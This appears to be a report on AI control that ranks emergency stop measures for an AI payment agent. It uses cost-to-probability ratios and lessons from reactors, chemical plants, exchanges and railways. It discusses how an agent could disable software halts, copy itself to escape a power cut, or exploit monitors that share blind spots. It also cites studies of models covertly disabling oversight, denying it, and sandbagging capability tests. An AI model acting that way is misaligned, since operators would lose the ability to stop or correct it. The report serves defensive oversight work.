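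| Administrator credentials | Everything behind the same login | Suspend the login and try every measure with what remains |
| Network path | Alarms, stop commands and internet calls between staff | Disconnect the usual link and try from another place |
| Cloud provider | Controls, monitoring and logs in the same cloud | Block all of the provider's management services in a duplicate system |
| Same model family as agent and monitor | Every measure that waits for the monitor's alarm | Plant misbehaviour and compare what monitors from different families miss |
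| Same staff on call | Every measure that waits for a person | Run an unannounced exercise in which the first person does not answer |
| Stop software the agent can reach | The stop itself and the record of whether it worked | Give a tester only the agent's permissions and have them try to disable it |

A complete outage at the cloud provider is often less dangerous than a partial one, because it also stops any agent running there. An outage of only the provider's login or management services is worse, because the machines keep running and staff may be unable to shut them down. A second cloud provider helps only if staff can reach it without the first.

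A monitor from the same family as the agent may overlook the same things, since the two models probably share much of their training. Suppose a company plants 100 pieces of misbehaviour and each of two monitors misses 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about four of the same pieces. If they miss 15 of the same pieces, adding the second monitor reduces the misses only from 20 to 15. Models from different developers may also share blind spots, so the company should count their shared misses before treating them as separate layers.

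Staff are easy to overlook because they don't appear on a software diagram. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers it hard to expect fewer than one failure in 100 when people have to start a blowout preventer manually. A deputy is a backup only if they have the right permissions and have practised using them.

The last dependency on the list is the one an agent could exploit on purpose. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advises against relying solely on safeguards built into the model or its agent framework, because an agent may bypass them. Like the copied logs, the software that sends the stop command should be on a machine where the agent has no account.

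### Removing one dependency at a time

A company can test for these weaknesses with a copy of the payment agent that can make only tiny payments from a test account. Staff first check that each measure stops the copy when nothing is wrong. They then remove one dependency, such as the company login, and try each measure alone, restarting the copy after each attempt. They record which measures work and how long each takes, then restore the dependency before removing the next one. If a drill also weakens control of the real agent, staff should pause that agent until the drill is over.

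The results might look like this.

| Removed | Halt the harness | Stop the cloud job | Revoke on the bank's website | Telephone the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Cloud console | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| Company login | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Office internet link | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| First engineer on call | Works | Works | Fails | Works |

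In this invented example, the company has four measures, but if it loses access to the company login, only a telephone call still works. The call may take half an hour and may be possible only when the bank is open. The cheapest improvement is probably an emergency account that can halt the harness without using the company login. The third row of the table would then have two working measures, one of them fast.

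Removing one dependency at a time won't reveal failures that appear only when two are missing together. Seven dependencies make 21 pairs, which may take too long to test, but a company should test the pairs that a single event could plausibly remove, such as the office internet link and the engineer who works there.

The answers also go out of date. Carlucci and colleagues found that ordinary variation in daily work could gradually erode the independence of safeguards at an AI company. They observe that code reviewers examine changes individually, not their combined effect. One sensible change might move the monitor to the agent's cloud account to save money, and another might put the emergency account behind the company login for security. Neither reviewer would necessarily notice that two fallbacks were no longer independent. Tests after each change should therefore include the relevant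 part of this drill.

### What diversity costs

Several different kinds of measure cost more to maintain than several copies of one kind, because each kind needs its own instructions, tests and trained staff. Each also gives people another chance to make a mistake. The Deepwater Horizon's second control unit was meant to make the system more reliable, but it added wiring that somebody could get wrong.

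Adding automatic measures also causes more false activations. Suppose a monitor misses one forged invoice in 100 and wrongly stops one genuine payment in 100. The table shows the effect of the company adding more monitors with the same error rates, assuming their mistakes are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Forgeries missed | Genuine payments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
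| Either of two can stop the payment | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Both of two must agree | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three must agree | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 3,400 |

It therefore makes sense to let either monitor trigger a narrow stop, such as holding one invoice, but to require two of three monitors to agree on a stop that affects the whole company. Shared blind spots weaken the two-of-three arrangement too. If 10% of each monitor's misses have a common cause, this arrangement will miss about one forgery in 800.

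A fallback that people use only after the first measure has failed, such as the telephone call to the bank or a trained employee at the breaker, adds diversity with very few extra false alarms. It helps only if someone notices the first failure in time.

An emergency account outside the company login gives an attacker another way in. The company can keep the account's security key in a safe, alert several people whenever anyone uses the account, and test it every month so that nobody discovers during an emergency that it has expired.

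## Putting the measures in order, with a worked example

For each of its stop measures, the company with the payment agent now has an estimate of how often it works, an estimate of the harm it does, and a list of the weaknesses it shares with the others. If staff try the measures one at a time until one works, and the measures fail independently, they can find the order with the least expected harm by doing one division per measure.

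### The ratio rule

Measures should be tried in rising order of cost divided by probability of success. Suppose measure A costs 10 and works half the time, while measure B costs 18 and always works. Their ratios are 20 and 18, so B should go first even though it costs more. Starting with B costs 18, while starting with A costs an average of 19, because B is also needed half the time (10 + 0.5 × 18).

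To prove the rule, take any order and pick two measures that are next to each other in it. Call their costs c₁ and c₂ and their probabilities of success p₁ and p₂. If everything before them has failed, the expected cost of trying these two is

first then second: c₁ + (1 − p₁) × c₂

second then first: c₂ + (1 − p₂) × c₁

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves p₂c₁ − p₁c₂. The upper order has the lower total when this difference is negative, which happens exactly when c₁ ÷ p₁ is smaller than c₂ ÷ p₂. Swapping the two measures affects nothing else. Staff have already tried the earlier measures, and they reach the later ones only if both of these fail, which is equally likely in either order.

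If an order breaks the rule, at least one measure comes directly before another with a lower ratio, and swapping the two lowers the expected cost. Repeating such swaps puts the measures in rising order of their ratios. No other order has a lower expected cost, though measures with equal ratios can go in either order.

### Where the rule comes from

The rule began in factory inspection. *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (Grieshop, 1972) credits Price with stating the problem in 1959. An inspector runs several tests on an item and rejects it as soon as it fails one, so the order of the tests affects the average cost. Price's method was to calculate the cost of every possible sequence. Mitten proved in 1960 that the inspector can find the lowest-cost order by dividing each test's cost by the probability that the item fails it, then running the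 tests from the lowest result to the highest. For ten tests, this takes ten divisions instead of a comparison of about 3.6 million sequences. Stop measures are similar because the first one that succeeds ends the emergency, just as the first failed test ends the inspection.

Simon and Kadane's *Optimal Problem-Solving Search* (1975) extended the idea to searches in which some steps have to come before others. A companion report the same year, Kadane and Simon's *Optimal Detection Search*, proved a single theorem for two kinds of search. In one, each attempt succeeds or fails independently. In the other, an object is in one of several boxes, so failing to find it in one box makes it more likely to be in each of the others.

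Staff could face the second kind of search too. Suppose they halt the payment agent but payments continue, and they can see from the logs that a single source is still making them. The source is a background program with probability 60%, a helper agent with probability 30%, or a second copy of the agent with probability 10%. Stopping these costs 6, 1 and 2 units respectively, so the ratios of cost to probability are 10, 3.3 and 20. The helper has the lowest ratio, so staff should stop it first, although it is probably not the source. The expected cost is then 5.4 units, compared with 6.6 if they start with the background program. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) derives the same rule for finding the one faulty part in a machine.

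### A worked example

In an emergency, the cost of a measure includes what the agent does while staff are trying it:

cost = collateral harm + r × minutes the measure takes

Here r is the harm the agent does per minute. The formula includes the collateral harm whether or not the measure works, because a power cut that misses a copy of the agent running elsewhere still stops everything else on the circuit.

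The numbers below are invented. A unit of harm could be £100, and the agent is doing 2 units of harm a minute.

| Measure | Probability of success | Collateral harm | Minutes | Cost at r = 2 | Cost ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Isolation (credentials and network) | 0.95 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 31.6 |
| Power cut | 0.99 | 300 | 1 | 302 | 305 |

The rule puts the halt first, isolation second and the power cut last. Staff always pay for the halt. They pay for isolation in the 20% of emergencies where the halt fails, and for the power cut in the 1% where both fail:

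3 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.20 × 0.05 × 302 = 12.02

Starting with the power cut costs about 302, roughly 25 times as much. All three measures fail in 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of emergencies, or one in 10,000, whichever order staff choose. With these assumptions, using the most reliable measure first does not make the agent more likely to stop in the end.

The order changes if the agent does harm faster. Isolation takes five minutes and the power cut takes one, so each extra unit of harm per minute adds five units to the cost of isolation and only one to the cost of the power cut. Their ratios are equal when

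(20 + 5r) ÷ 0.95 = (300 + r) ÷ 0.99

which gives r ≈ 66. Above that, the power cut should come before isolation. The same calculation for the halt and the power cut gives r ≈ 1,258, and above that the power cut should go first. The table compares the three orders at different rates of harm.

| Order | r = 2 | r = 100 | r = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, isolation, power cut | 12 | 209 | 4,028 |
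| Halt, power cut, isolation | 63 | 182 | 2,481 |
| Power cut, halt, isolation | 302 | 402 | 2,340 |

The company only needs to know whether r is below 66, between 66 and 1,258, or higher, though the answer may change during the day. For example, an agent that pays small invoices all morning could do far more harm per minute once it starts on the payroll.

Speeding up a measure can move it up the list without making it more reliable. If the company reduced the time isolation takes from five minutes to one, for example by making its tokens expire sooner, isolation would rank above the power cut until r reached about 6,600, instead of 66.

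### When to skip a measure

A measure's ratio is also the amount of harm above which the measure is worth trying. Suppose only one measure is left, and the agent will do L units of harm if nobody stops it. Doing nothing means a loss of L. Trying the measure means a loss of c plus a 1 − p chance of still losing L, so it is worth trying only if L is greater than c ÷ p.

For the power cut, that means about 305 units. If the bank will close the agent's account in an hour anyway, and the agent can do only 100 units of harm before then, staff should leave the power on. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, from 1969, has a similar result for a search in which every find is worth the same. The searcher should either look in the box with the best ratio or give up.

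Staff may also have reason to skip a measure in the middle of the list. Suppose the halt has failed in a way that makes isolation less likely to work. Trying isolation adds 30 units to the total at r = 2, and if it works it avoids the 302 units that the power cut would add. It is therefore worth trying first only if its probability of success is above 30 ÷ 302, or about 10%. Below that, staff with the authority to skip a step should go straight to the power cut. They can still try isolation afterwards if the power cut fails and the agent could do enough further harm to justify it.

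The threshold rises quickly with r because isolation is slow. At r = 20, staff should skip isolation if its chance of success is below about 38%. At r = 50, the threshold is about 77%.

The failed halt alone can't reduce isolation's chance of success to 10%. If the original estimate of 95% was right, isolation fails in 5 of every 100 emergencies, while the halt fails in 20. Even if all 5 isolation failures occur among those 20 emergencies, isolation still works in the other 15, so its chance of success after a failed halt is at least 75%.

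Isolation's chance of success can fall to 10%, depending on why the halt failed. If the company login was down, isolation through the same login will almost certainly fail too. If the harness merely crashed, isolation may work as well as ever. At r = 2, spending a minute finding out which happened adds 2 units, while a failed isolation attempt adds 30. The company can save most of that minute by making its halt script log the reason for any failure.

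### Measures that share a weakness

When failures are unrelated, one measure's failure is no evidence about whether the remaining measures will work, so the company loses nothing by printing the order on a card and following it. Tan and Nagarajan (2026) note in *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* that a fixed order is simpler and faster to use than one that depends on earlier results, though it can do worse in more complicated problems.

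Shared weaknesses can change the best order. Suppose the company studies 100 past emergencies and drills and works out which measures would have stopped the agent in each. The halt would have worked in 80, revocation through the company login in 90, and a phone call to the bank in 70. The halt costs 3 units, revocation 30 and the call 40.

| Measure | Works in all 100 cases | Ratio | Works in the 20 cases the halt misses | Ratio in those cases |
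|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | 90 | 33 | 10 | 60 |
| Telephone call | 70 | 57 | 16 | 50 |

The telephone call should come second, even though revocation ranks second across all 100 cases. Staff try a second measure only when the halt has failed, and in those cases the call has the better ratio because it doesn't depend on the login. This order lowers the expected loss from 13.0 to 12.2 units. The reduction is small here, but it would grow if harm built up faster.

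Researchers call this a greedy method. At each step, it drops the cases that earlier measures would have stopped and picks the measure with the best ratio for the remaining cases. *The pipelined set cover problem* (Munagala, Babu and colleagues, 2005) analyses the method for database searches, where the results of different filters may be related.

The greedy method does not always find the best order. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of the field, reports that the general problem with related outcomes is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. One known method has an expected cost of at most four times the lowest possible. An operator with five measures has only 120 orders to compare, so a computer can check them all. But this comparison requires data on which measures fail in the same emergencies, and a beta factor gives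 only an overall rate.

### Steps that must come first

Some steps only make another measure possible. Suppose a technician has to drive half an hour to the data centre. At r = 2 the drive adds 60 units, and since it never stops the agent by itself, it has no useful ratio. The company should combine the drive with the measure it makes possible.

Suppose driving to the data centre costs 60 units, and unplugging the cables costs another 40 and works 70% of the time. Dividing the total cost of 100 by 0.7 gives a ratio of 143. A remote measure that costs 60 units and works 60% of the time has a ratio of 100, so staff should try it first. But if the technician is already at the data centre, unplugging the cables has a ratio of only 57 and should come before the remote measure.

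Geiger and Barnett's *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches* explains the same idea with Simon and Kadane's example of buried treasure. A digger has to remove the upper layers of soil before the lower ones. An unpromising top layer may be worth removing if a promising one lies just beneath it, so the digger should judge the two as a block.

Their method builds up these blocks until the order is complete. They also describe cases where no fixed order is best, because the result of one step changes which step should come next. An agent's records could have that effect, for example by revealing helper agents that nobody knew about. The card should therefore have a branch for such discoveries.

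Two measures may also share a first step. Once the technician has driven to the data centre, both the cables and the circuit breakers are within reach. The simple ratio rule then no longer applies, because it assumes that a measure's cost does not depend on what staff have already done. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (2013) states the same assumption for repairs to machines. *The Cost of Troubleshooting Cost Clusters with Inside Information* (2012) studies repairs that share a first step, such as those to several parts behind one cover.

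### When delay lets the system spread

The worked example assumes that the power cut works just as well after the other measures have failed. If the agent can copy itself to machines elsewhere, every minute makes a power cut at one site less likely to stop it. Suppose the power cut's probability of success falls from 0.99 at the start to 0.60 by the time staff have tried the halt and isolation, six minutes later. The chance that all three measures fail rises to

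0.20 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.004

or one in 250, forty times higher than before.

At r = 2, the choice of order now depends on L, the loss if every measure fails. Trying the halt, isolation and the power cut in that order gives an expected loss of 12 units plus 0.004 × L. Starting with the power cut gives about 302 units plus 0.0001 × L, assuming that the halt and isolation work as well later as they would have at the start. Starting with the power cut is the better of the two when L is more than about 74,000 units.

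But when L is between about 16,000 and 367,000 units, the cheapest of all six orders is to try the halt, cut the power immediately if it fails, and leave isolation until last. This assumes that the power cut becomes less reliable at a steady rate, so that it still has a 92.5% chance of working after one minute. The order works well because the halt takes only a minute and often succeeds. Isolation is the slow step, and most of the spreading happens while staff wait for it.

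Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, automated systems might compete for a resource until they exhaust it, and breaking the link between them ends the harm. For these cases, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that are quick to reset. For a system that is working against its operators, he recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures, because the system will adapt to each response.

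The spreading example gives a reason to be careful with that escalation, because a system that resists its operators is also the most likely to treat a failed attempt to stop it as a warning and copy itself elsewhere. Escalating one step at a time therefore suits such a system only if the early steps are very quick, or if the system is already inside a boundary it can't cross. Gruetzemacher notes that some incidents could develop faster than people can make decisions. His case for escalation is stronger for measures such as shutting down a national power grid, where a mistake could do enormous harm.

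### Four policies compared

An operator may prefer a simple policy to a calculation, so the table applies four common ones to the worked example, along with the order that did well against a spreading agent. "All at once" means starting all three measures in the same minute. The bundle starts the halt and isolation together and cuts the power only if both fail. The last column assumes that the power cut becomes less reliable at the same steady rate as before and that a total failure causes a loss of 100,000 units. The other columns leave out this loss, which would add the same amount to every row.

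| Policy | r = 2 | r = 100 | r = 2,000 | r = 2, spreading agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harmful first (halt, isolation, power cut) | 12 | 209 | 4,028 | 412 |
| Most reliable first (power cut, isolation, halt) | 302 | 405 | 2,401 | 312 |
| All at once | 323 | 422 | 2,337 | 333 |
| Bundle, then power cut | 28 | 205 | 3,644 | 363 |
| Halt, power cut, isolation | 63 | 182 | 2,481 | 139 |

Trying the least harmful measure first is best when the agent does harm slowly, the mild measures are quick, and waiting doesn't weaken the later ones. Many ordinary faults in a company's own agents meet these conditions. But a harmless measure can be a poor first choice if it is slow. An instruction to stop does no collateral harm, but it might take ten minutes to reach a busy agent. If it works half the time, its ratio at r = 2 is 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40, so it should come after isolation.

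Trying the most reliable measure first makes sense when a total failure would be disastrous and every minute of delay makes success less likely, or when that measure does little harm. In the worked example, this order does badly at r = 2 because the power cut is only slightly more reliable than isolation but does fifteen times as much collateral harm.

Starting all the measures at once suits an agent that does harm very quickly. In the example, when r exceeds about 1,750, this beats every order that tries them one at a time. But the halt is useless if isolation cuts the connection that carries the halt command.

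Unpredictable delays are another reason to start several measures together. In *An Analytic Model for Colluding Processes*, Watt shows that when only one of several computing tasks has to succeed, running them in parallel can finish sooner on average than running them one after another in any order, even on a single processor.

Suppose two measures are certain to work, but each is equally likely to take one minute or an hour. An engineer who starts one and waits for it to finish will take 30.5 minutes on average. If the engineer switches to the other measure after one minute without success, and returns to the first if the second also takes more than a minute, the average falls to about 16 minutes. Staff should therefore set a time limit for each measure instead of waiting for it to fail before trying the next.

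The bundle suits measures that do little harm and take different amounts of time. Staff can begin isolation without waiting for a halt to fail, but isolation does its full harm even when the halt would have been enough. With isolation at 20 units, the bundle is never the least harmful choice in the example. If isolation did only 2 units of harm, the bundle would be the least harmful choice in the table for r between 8 and about 92. Measures that share an initial burden also suit a bundle, since staff bear that burden only once.

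The best approach, both at r = 100 and against the spreading agent, is to make one quick attempt at a halt and then cut the power, which is not one of the four policies. An operator who plans to escalate gradually should therefore check whether a slow measure in the middle of the list is worth the time it takes.

### Ranking with uncertain probabilities

A few dozen drills give only a range for a measure's reliability, but that may be enough to put the measures in order. Suppose the halt works between 50% and 90% of the time, isolation between 70% and 98%, and the power cut between 90% and 99.5%. The table gives the resulting range for each ratio.

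| Measure | Ratio at r = 2 | Ratio at r = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 3.3 to 6 | 68 to 122 |
| Isolation | 31 to 43 | 327 to 457 |
| Power cut | 304 to 336 | 362 to 400 |

At r = 2 the ranges do not overlap, so the order is the same wherever the true values lie within them. Better estimates of reliability would not be worth the effort, because the costs differ so much. If isolation works 95% of the time, the halt belongs first as long as it works more than about 10% of the time.

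At r = 60 the ranges for isolation and the power cut overlap, so the company could choose the order with the lowest worst-case expected cost. Tan and Nagarajan study this approach for a harder problem, in which a given number of tests have to pass and the tester knows only a range for each probability. They show that when all tests cost the same, ranking them by one end of their ranges gives a worst-case expected cost at most twice the lowest possible.

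The problem is much easier for stop measures, because one success is enough. Lowering any measure's probability of success can only make staff more likely to need the later ones, so the worst case has every measure at the bottom of its range, and the company can apply the ratio rule to these lower limits. At r = 60, the power cut (400) then comes before isolation (457), whereas isolation came first under the original single estimates.

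The cautious order puts the power cut ahead of isolation. If the original estimates are correct, this raises the expected cost only slightly, from about 129 to 134 units. If all the measures are as unreliable as the ranges allow, it lowers the expected cost from 275 to 257. Swapping two measures with similar ratios barely changes the expected cost, so ordering errors matter most when the ratios are very different.

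A forecast can be accurate overall and still contain that kind of error. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) notes that two forecasts may give the right answer the same probability but lead to very different search costs, because they rank the wrong answers differently. The company should therefore recalculate the order with each estimate at both ends of its range, and spend its testing time on the estimates that change the order.

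Ranking by lower limits also moves an untested measure to the end of the list, because its lower limit is close to zero. Testing can move it back up. After 29 tests without a failure, isolation's lower limit would be about 90%. At r = 2, its ratio would then be about 33, which would return it to second place.

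## Where tiered safety designs from other fields fail to transfer

The ratio rule requires estimates of how often each stop measure works and how much harm it does. An operator who lacks these estimates and copies an order that works for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, stock exchanges or railways may put the wrong measure first, because each order suits the hazards of its own field, and those differ from the hazards of AI systems.

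### How four older designs work

In a nuclear reactor, an automatic shutdown, called a scram, inserts neutron-absorbing rods within a few seconds of a measurement crossing its limit. If the rods stick in a boiling water reactor, operators can pump in a boron solution, which also absorbs neutrons. The rods come first because pumping in boron takes much longer and the plant has to clean it out of the cooling water before restarting. Boron, like the liquid injected in a CANDU reactor, is a good backup because whatever jams a rod is unlikely to block a pump.

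A process plant has four layers of protection. If the pressure in a vessel rises too far, an alarm sounds, and an operator may fix the problem by adjusting a valve, which costs almost nothing. At a higher pressure, an automatic system shuts the process down and the plant loses production. At a still higher pressure, a relief valve opens and releases some of the contents. Walls or basins around the vessel hold what escapes. The rising pressure triggers the alarm, the shutdown and the relief valve in turn, so nobody has to decide when to escalate.

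The plant's order also reflects the danger of stopping abruptly. Perez explains that a running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, so a careless halt can cause the release operators wanted to prevent. The early steps depend on people understanding what they see. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms signaled high pressure, but the operators blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The toxic gas that escaped killed four workers.

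American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. These short halts do not apply late in the afternoon. If the index falls 20%, the exchanges close for the day. A short halt gives traders time to check the news and find buyers, and does little harm if the fall was a mistake. Gruetzemacher cites market halts and emergency reactor shutdowns as models for automatic circuit breakers in AI.

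When a train stops, the railway has to protect both it and the trains behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, clipping detonators to the rail on the way. These small charges exploded under the wheels of an approaching train. A driver who heard one had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. Today a crew can clip a wire across both rails, so that the signalling system registers that stretch of track as occupied and turns the signals behind it to danger.

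Pulling the passenger alarm on a train between stations usually alerts the driver without applying the brakes, so the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. The person who notices the danger often knows too little to decide where the train should stop.

### Perez's four types

Perez uses the escalator, the process plant, the railway and agentic AI as four types of stopping problem. The table condenses his comparison.

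| Type | What makes stopping difficult | Who can stop it | What justifies a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Very little, since the stop is immediate and usually safe | Anyone present | A hazard that anyone can see |
| Process plant | An abrupt stop can cause an accident | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Measurements that cross limits set in advance |
| Railway | Stopping one train affects the others | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Rules for each role, and a signal that reaches somebody able to act |
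| Agentic AI | Halting one part may leave others running, and the system may work around the halt | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for one part | Mostly the company's own judgement, on evidence the system may have corrupted |

Perez claims that railways and chemical plants are hard to stop for different reasons, not that a railway is always harder to stop. An AI agent can combine all of these difficulties. It may need an orderly stop, several organisations may have to coordinate that stop, and the agent may resist.

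His types explain why authority and knowledge become harder to bring together, but not which of the engineers' calculations still work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI disrupts nearly all the premises behind safety cases, the structured arguments engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power use to show that a system is acceptably safe. It also concedes that those fields already deal with human operators, incomplete information and gradual drift. Seven of those fields' assumptions matter for ranking stop measures, and some hold better than others.

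### The hazard does not react to the safeguard

A relief valve does not make steam build up faster in a boiler, so engineers can choose a pressure threshold once, publish it, and treat the valve's failures as random. Perez observes that a train is hard to stop only because of its momentum, and a chemical reaction only because of thermodynamics, whereas a capable agent can work out how its operators might halt it and act to prevent them.

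Tiered safety designs assume that the hazard does not react to the safeguards, which is not always true even in older fields. In 2017, investigators found the Triton malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down, and they discovered it only because it accidentally caused a shutdown. In January 2016, China introduced trading halts for when the stock market fell 5% and 7%. The regulator suspended them after four trading days, saying that some investors had sold early as prices neared the threshold, which made the market fall faster. People reacted to the safeguards in both cases, but an AI system may itself react to the measures meant to contain it.

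Perez cites experiments in which models covertly disabled their oversight and later denied it, and others in which models deliberately failed tests of their abilities. He notes that the researchers used stylised dilemmas, that the models often suspected they were being tested, and that nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

Even rare resistance by the agent can make total failure much more likely. In the previous section's worked example, the halt, the isolation and the power cut all failed in one emergency in 10,000. Suppose that in 1% of emergencies the agent has already disabled the two software measures, the halt and the isolation, leaving only the power cut, which fails once in 100 attempts. The chance that everything fails roughly doubles, to one in 5,000. If the agent has done this in 10% of emergencies, the chance rises to about one in 900. Making the halt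 or the isolation more reliable would then help very little, because nearly all the total failures would occur when the agent had already disabled both.

An operator should record whether the agent could reach each measure. At least one measure has to be out of its reach, and staff should go straight to that one if the agent shows signs of resisting. The operator should also keep the thresholds that trigger a stop somewhere the agent cannot read them.

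### A safe state is known

For most machines, engineers can specify what state a shutdown should leave the machine in, though keeping it there may take continuous work. Just after an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, radioactive decay in the core still produces 6% or 7% as much heat as the reactor does at full power, so the reactor is safe only while something cools it.

On July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Perez recounts that the engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed,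 and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canadian and American authorities responded with orders on how to secure a parked train.

An AI agent needs to be secured after it is stopped, much as a parked train needs hand brakes. Suppose staff halt a payment agent's harness but leave its bank credential valid and its nightly restart in place. The agent stays stopped only until the control plane starts it again. Revoking the credential and cancelling the restart secure the agent because both measures remain in effect even if someone unaware of the emergency switches a server back on.

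Some AI systems have no known safe state. The EU AI Act does not define the term, and Perez points out that what counts as safe depends on which part of the system staff stop and what they preserve. He imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover.

The ranking should therefore state what condition each measure leaves behind and which further step secures it. If nobody can describe that condition, the estimate of collateral harm is unreliable, and the measure should rank lower until somebody can.

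### The hazard stays in one place

Gas escaping from a pressure vessel has to get past the vessel wall, then the relief system, then the basin outside. Because engineers know this path, they can put cheap protections close to the hazard and expensive ones further out. On a railway, problems can spread from train to train, but the trains are still confined to the track.

Perez lists six places where people can halt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the harness's server, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply. Acting at any one of them stops the agent only partially. If the company shuts down the harness's server, for example, the harness can start again on another. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face revealed a place his list missed, a shared store of software components. OpenAI's agents communicated through this store, which they were supposed to read but not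 modify. An operator who cut only the official links between the agents would have left them in contact.

Plant designers make physical containment the last safety layer. For AI it has to come first, because a boundary around a data centre can't stop a copy that has already left. Staff should set up the sandbox and network restrictions before the agent starts work. The list of stop measures then covers what to do within those restrictions.

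### Failure rates come from many comparable demands

A valve maker can estimate a valve's failure rate because thousands of similar valves wear out in similar ways. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that methods assuming random failures do not suit AI. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and recur until someone changes it. Ten thousand copies of a program share the same fault, so running more copies in the same conditions reveals nothing new.

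Despite Khlaaf's argument, counting failures can still be useful. If the conditions that expose a fault arise at a steady rate, so do the failures, and a company can measure how often they happen. But the measured rate applies only while those conditions last. Khlaaf's proposal that developers write down an operational design domain would help here. The term comes from self-driving cars and means the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the payment agent, these might include its suppliers, currencies, payment sizes and tools. If the company starts paying foreign suppliers, it should stop relying on failure rates from domestic payments.

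The emergencies themselves are even harder to count. Carlucci and colleagues note that there has never been a catastrophic loss of control over AI, and that nobody has an established way to break the path to one into steps and assign each a probability. A short record without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were constant, three years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year.

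They also found that several standard methods suit AI poorly. A fault tree traces an accident back to parts that failed, but an accident at an AI company can result from interactions between parts that all worked. A hazard and operability study looks for departures from a plant's intended operation, and assumes that the intended operation is clear and that nothing is working against it.

Layer of protection analysis can still help with forged invoices, because they arrive often enough to count. For a catastrophe, the analyst would be multiplying guessed probabilities. An operator does better to ask what would have to go wrong for each measure to fail, and to prefer measures whose ways of failing are few and easy to check.

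### The last barrier rests on physics

A spring holds a relief valve closed until the pressure is high enough to force it open. The hazard itself triggers the valve, so it needs no electricity, software or operator. Similarly, in reactors whose control rods hang from electromagnets, gravity drops the rods if the power fails.

AI operators can borrow part of the tiered safety designs used in other fields. For example, unplugging a cable isolates a machine whatever its software does. Gruetzemacher argues that people do not need to outsmart a superior AI system if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. His examples include hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation and a physical control that lets people quickly shut down energy infrastructure.

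But the trigger does not transfer to AI systems. A circuit breaker opens by itself when the current is too high. No physical quantity rises reliably with an agent's misbehaviour, so a person or a program has to notice the danger and order the stop. In the earlier example, the company did both in only 48% of dangerous episodes, so even a perfectly reliable power cut would have stopped the agent in fewer than half of them.

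The closest practical equivalent of a relief valve is a limit that works even if nobody detects misbehaviour. If the payment agent can draw only on an account holding £50,000, and the bank allows no overdraft, a forger can take at most £50,000 before somebody refills the account. Such a limit does not stop misbehaviour, but it caps the loss if every stop measure fails, which makes the harshest measures less likely to be worth using.

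### The system does not change between tests

A circuit breaker changes little in the month after it passes a test, and engineers can inspect its parts as they wear. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) studies how organisations come to accept warning signs as normal, as happened before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The paper notes that engineers could inspect the shuttle's rubber seals and measure their erosion, whereas with AI it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or just how the system works. It also says that people in AI safety are much more aware of the danger of normalising warning signs than NASA was at a comparable stage.

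A new model invalidates many old drills, and smaller changes can do the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that a model's behaviour depends strongly on its instructions, the documents it retrieves, its tools and how people use it. A clerk who connects the payment agent to a new database may change the agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same. One hazard Carlucci and colleagues identify is that safeguards no longer match what the deployed model can do.

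Each measure's ranking should lapse when the model, its tools or its permissions change, until staff repeat the relevant tests. Rankings stay valid longest for measures that depend least on the model's behaviour.

### There is time to work down the list

Plant engineers set the first alarm low enough to give an operator time to respond before the automatic shutdown. Railway engineers cannot change the physics of braking, as Perez notes, but regulators can limit speeds and set the distance between trains so that the brakes are good enough.

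AI agents may act too fast for tiered safety designs borrowed from other fields. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay, one of the controls in the published material they studied, is adequate given the speed of an AI agent. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds completes 180 actions in that time. Perez describes a scenario in which an agent sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations.

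Better monitoring can recover some of the lost time. Perez cites a study whose monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At ten seconds a step, that is 37 seconds of warning, enough for an automatic halt but not for a phone call to the bank.

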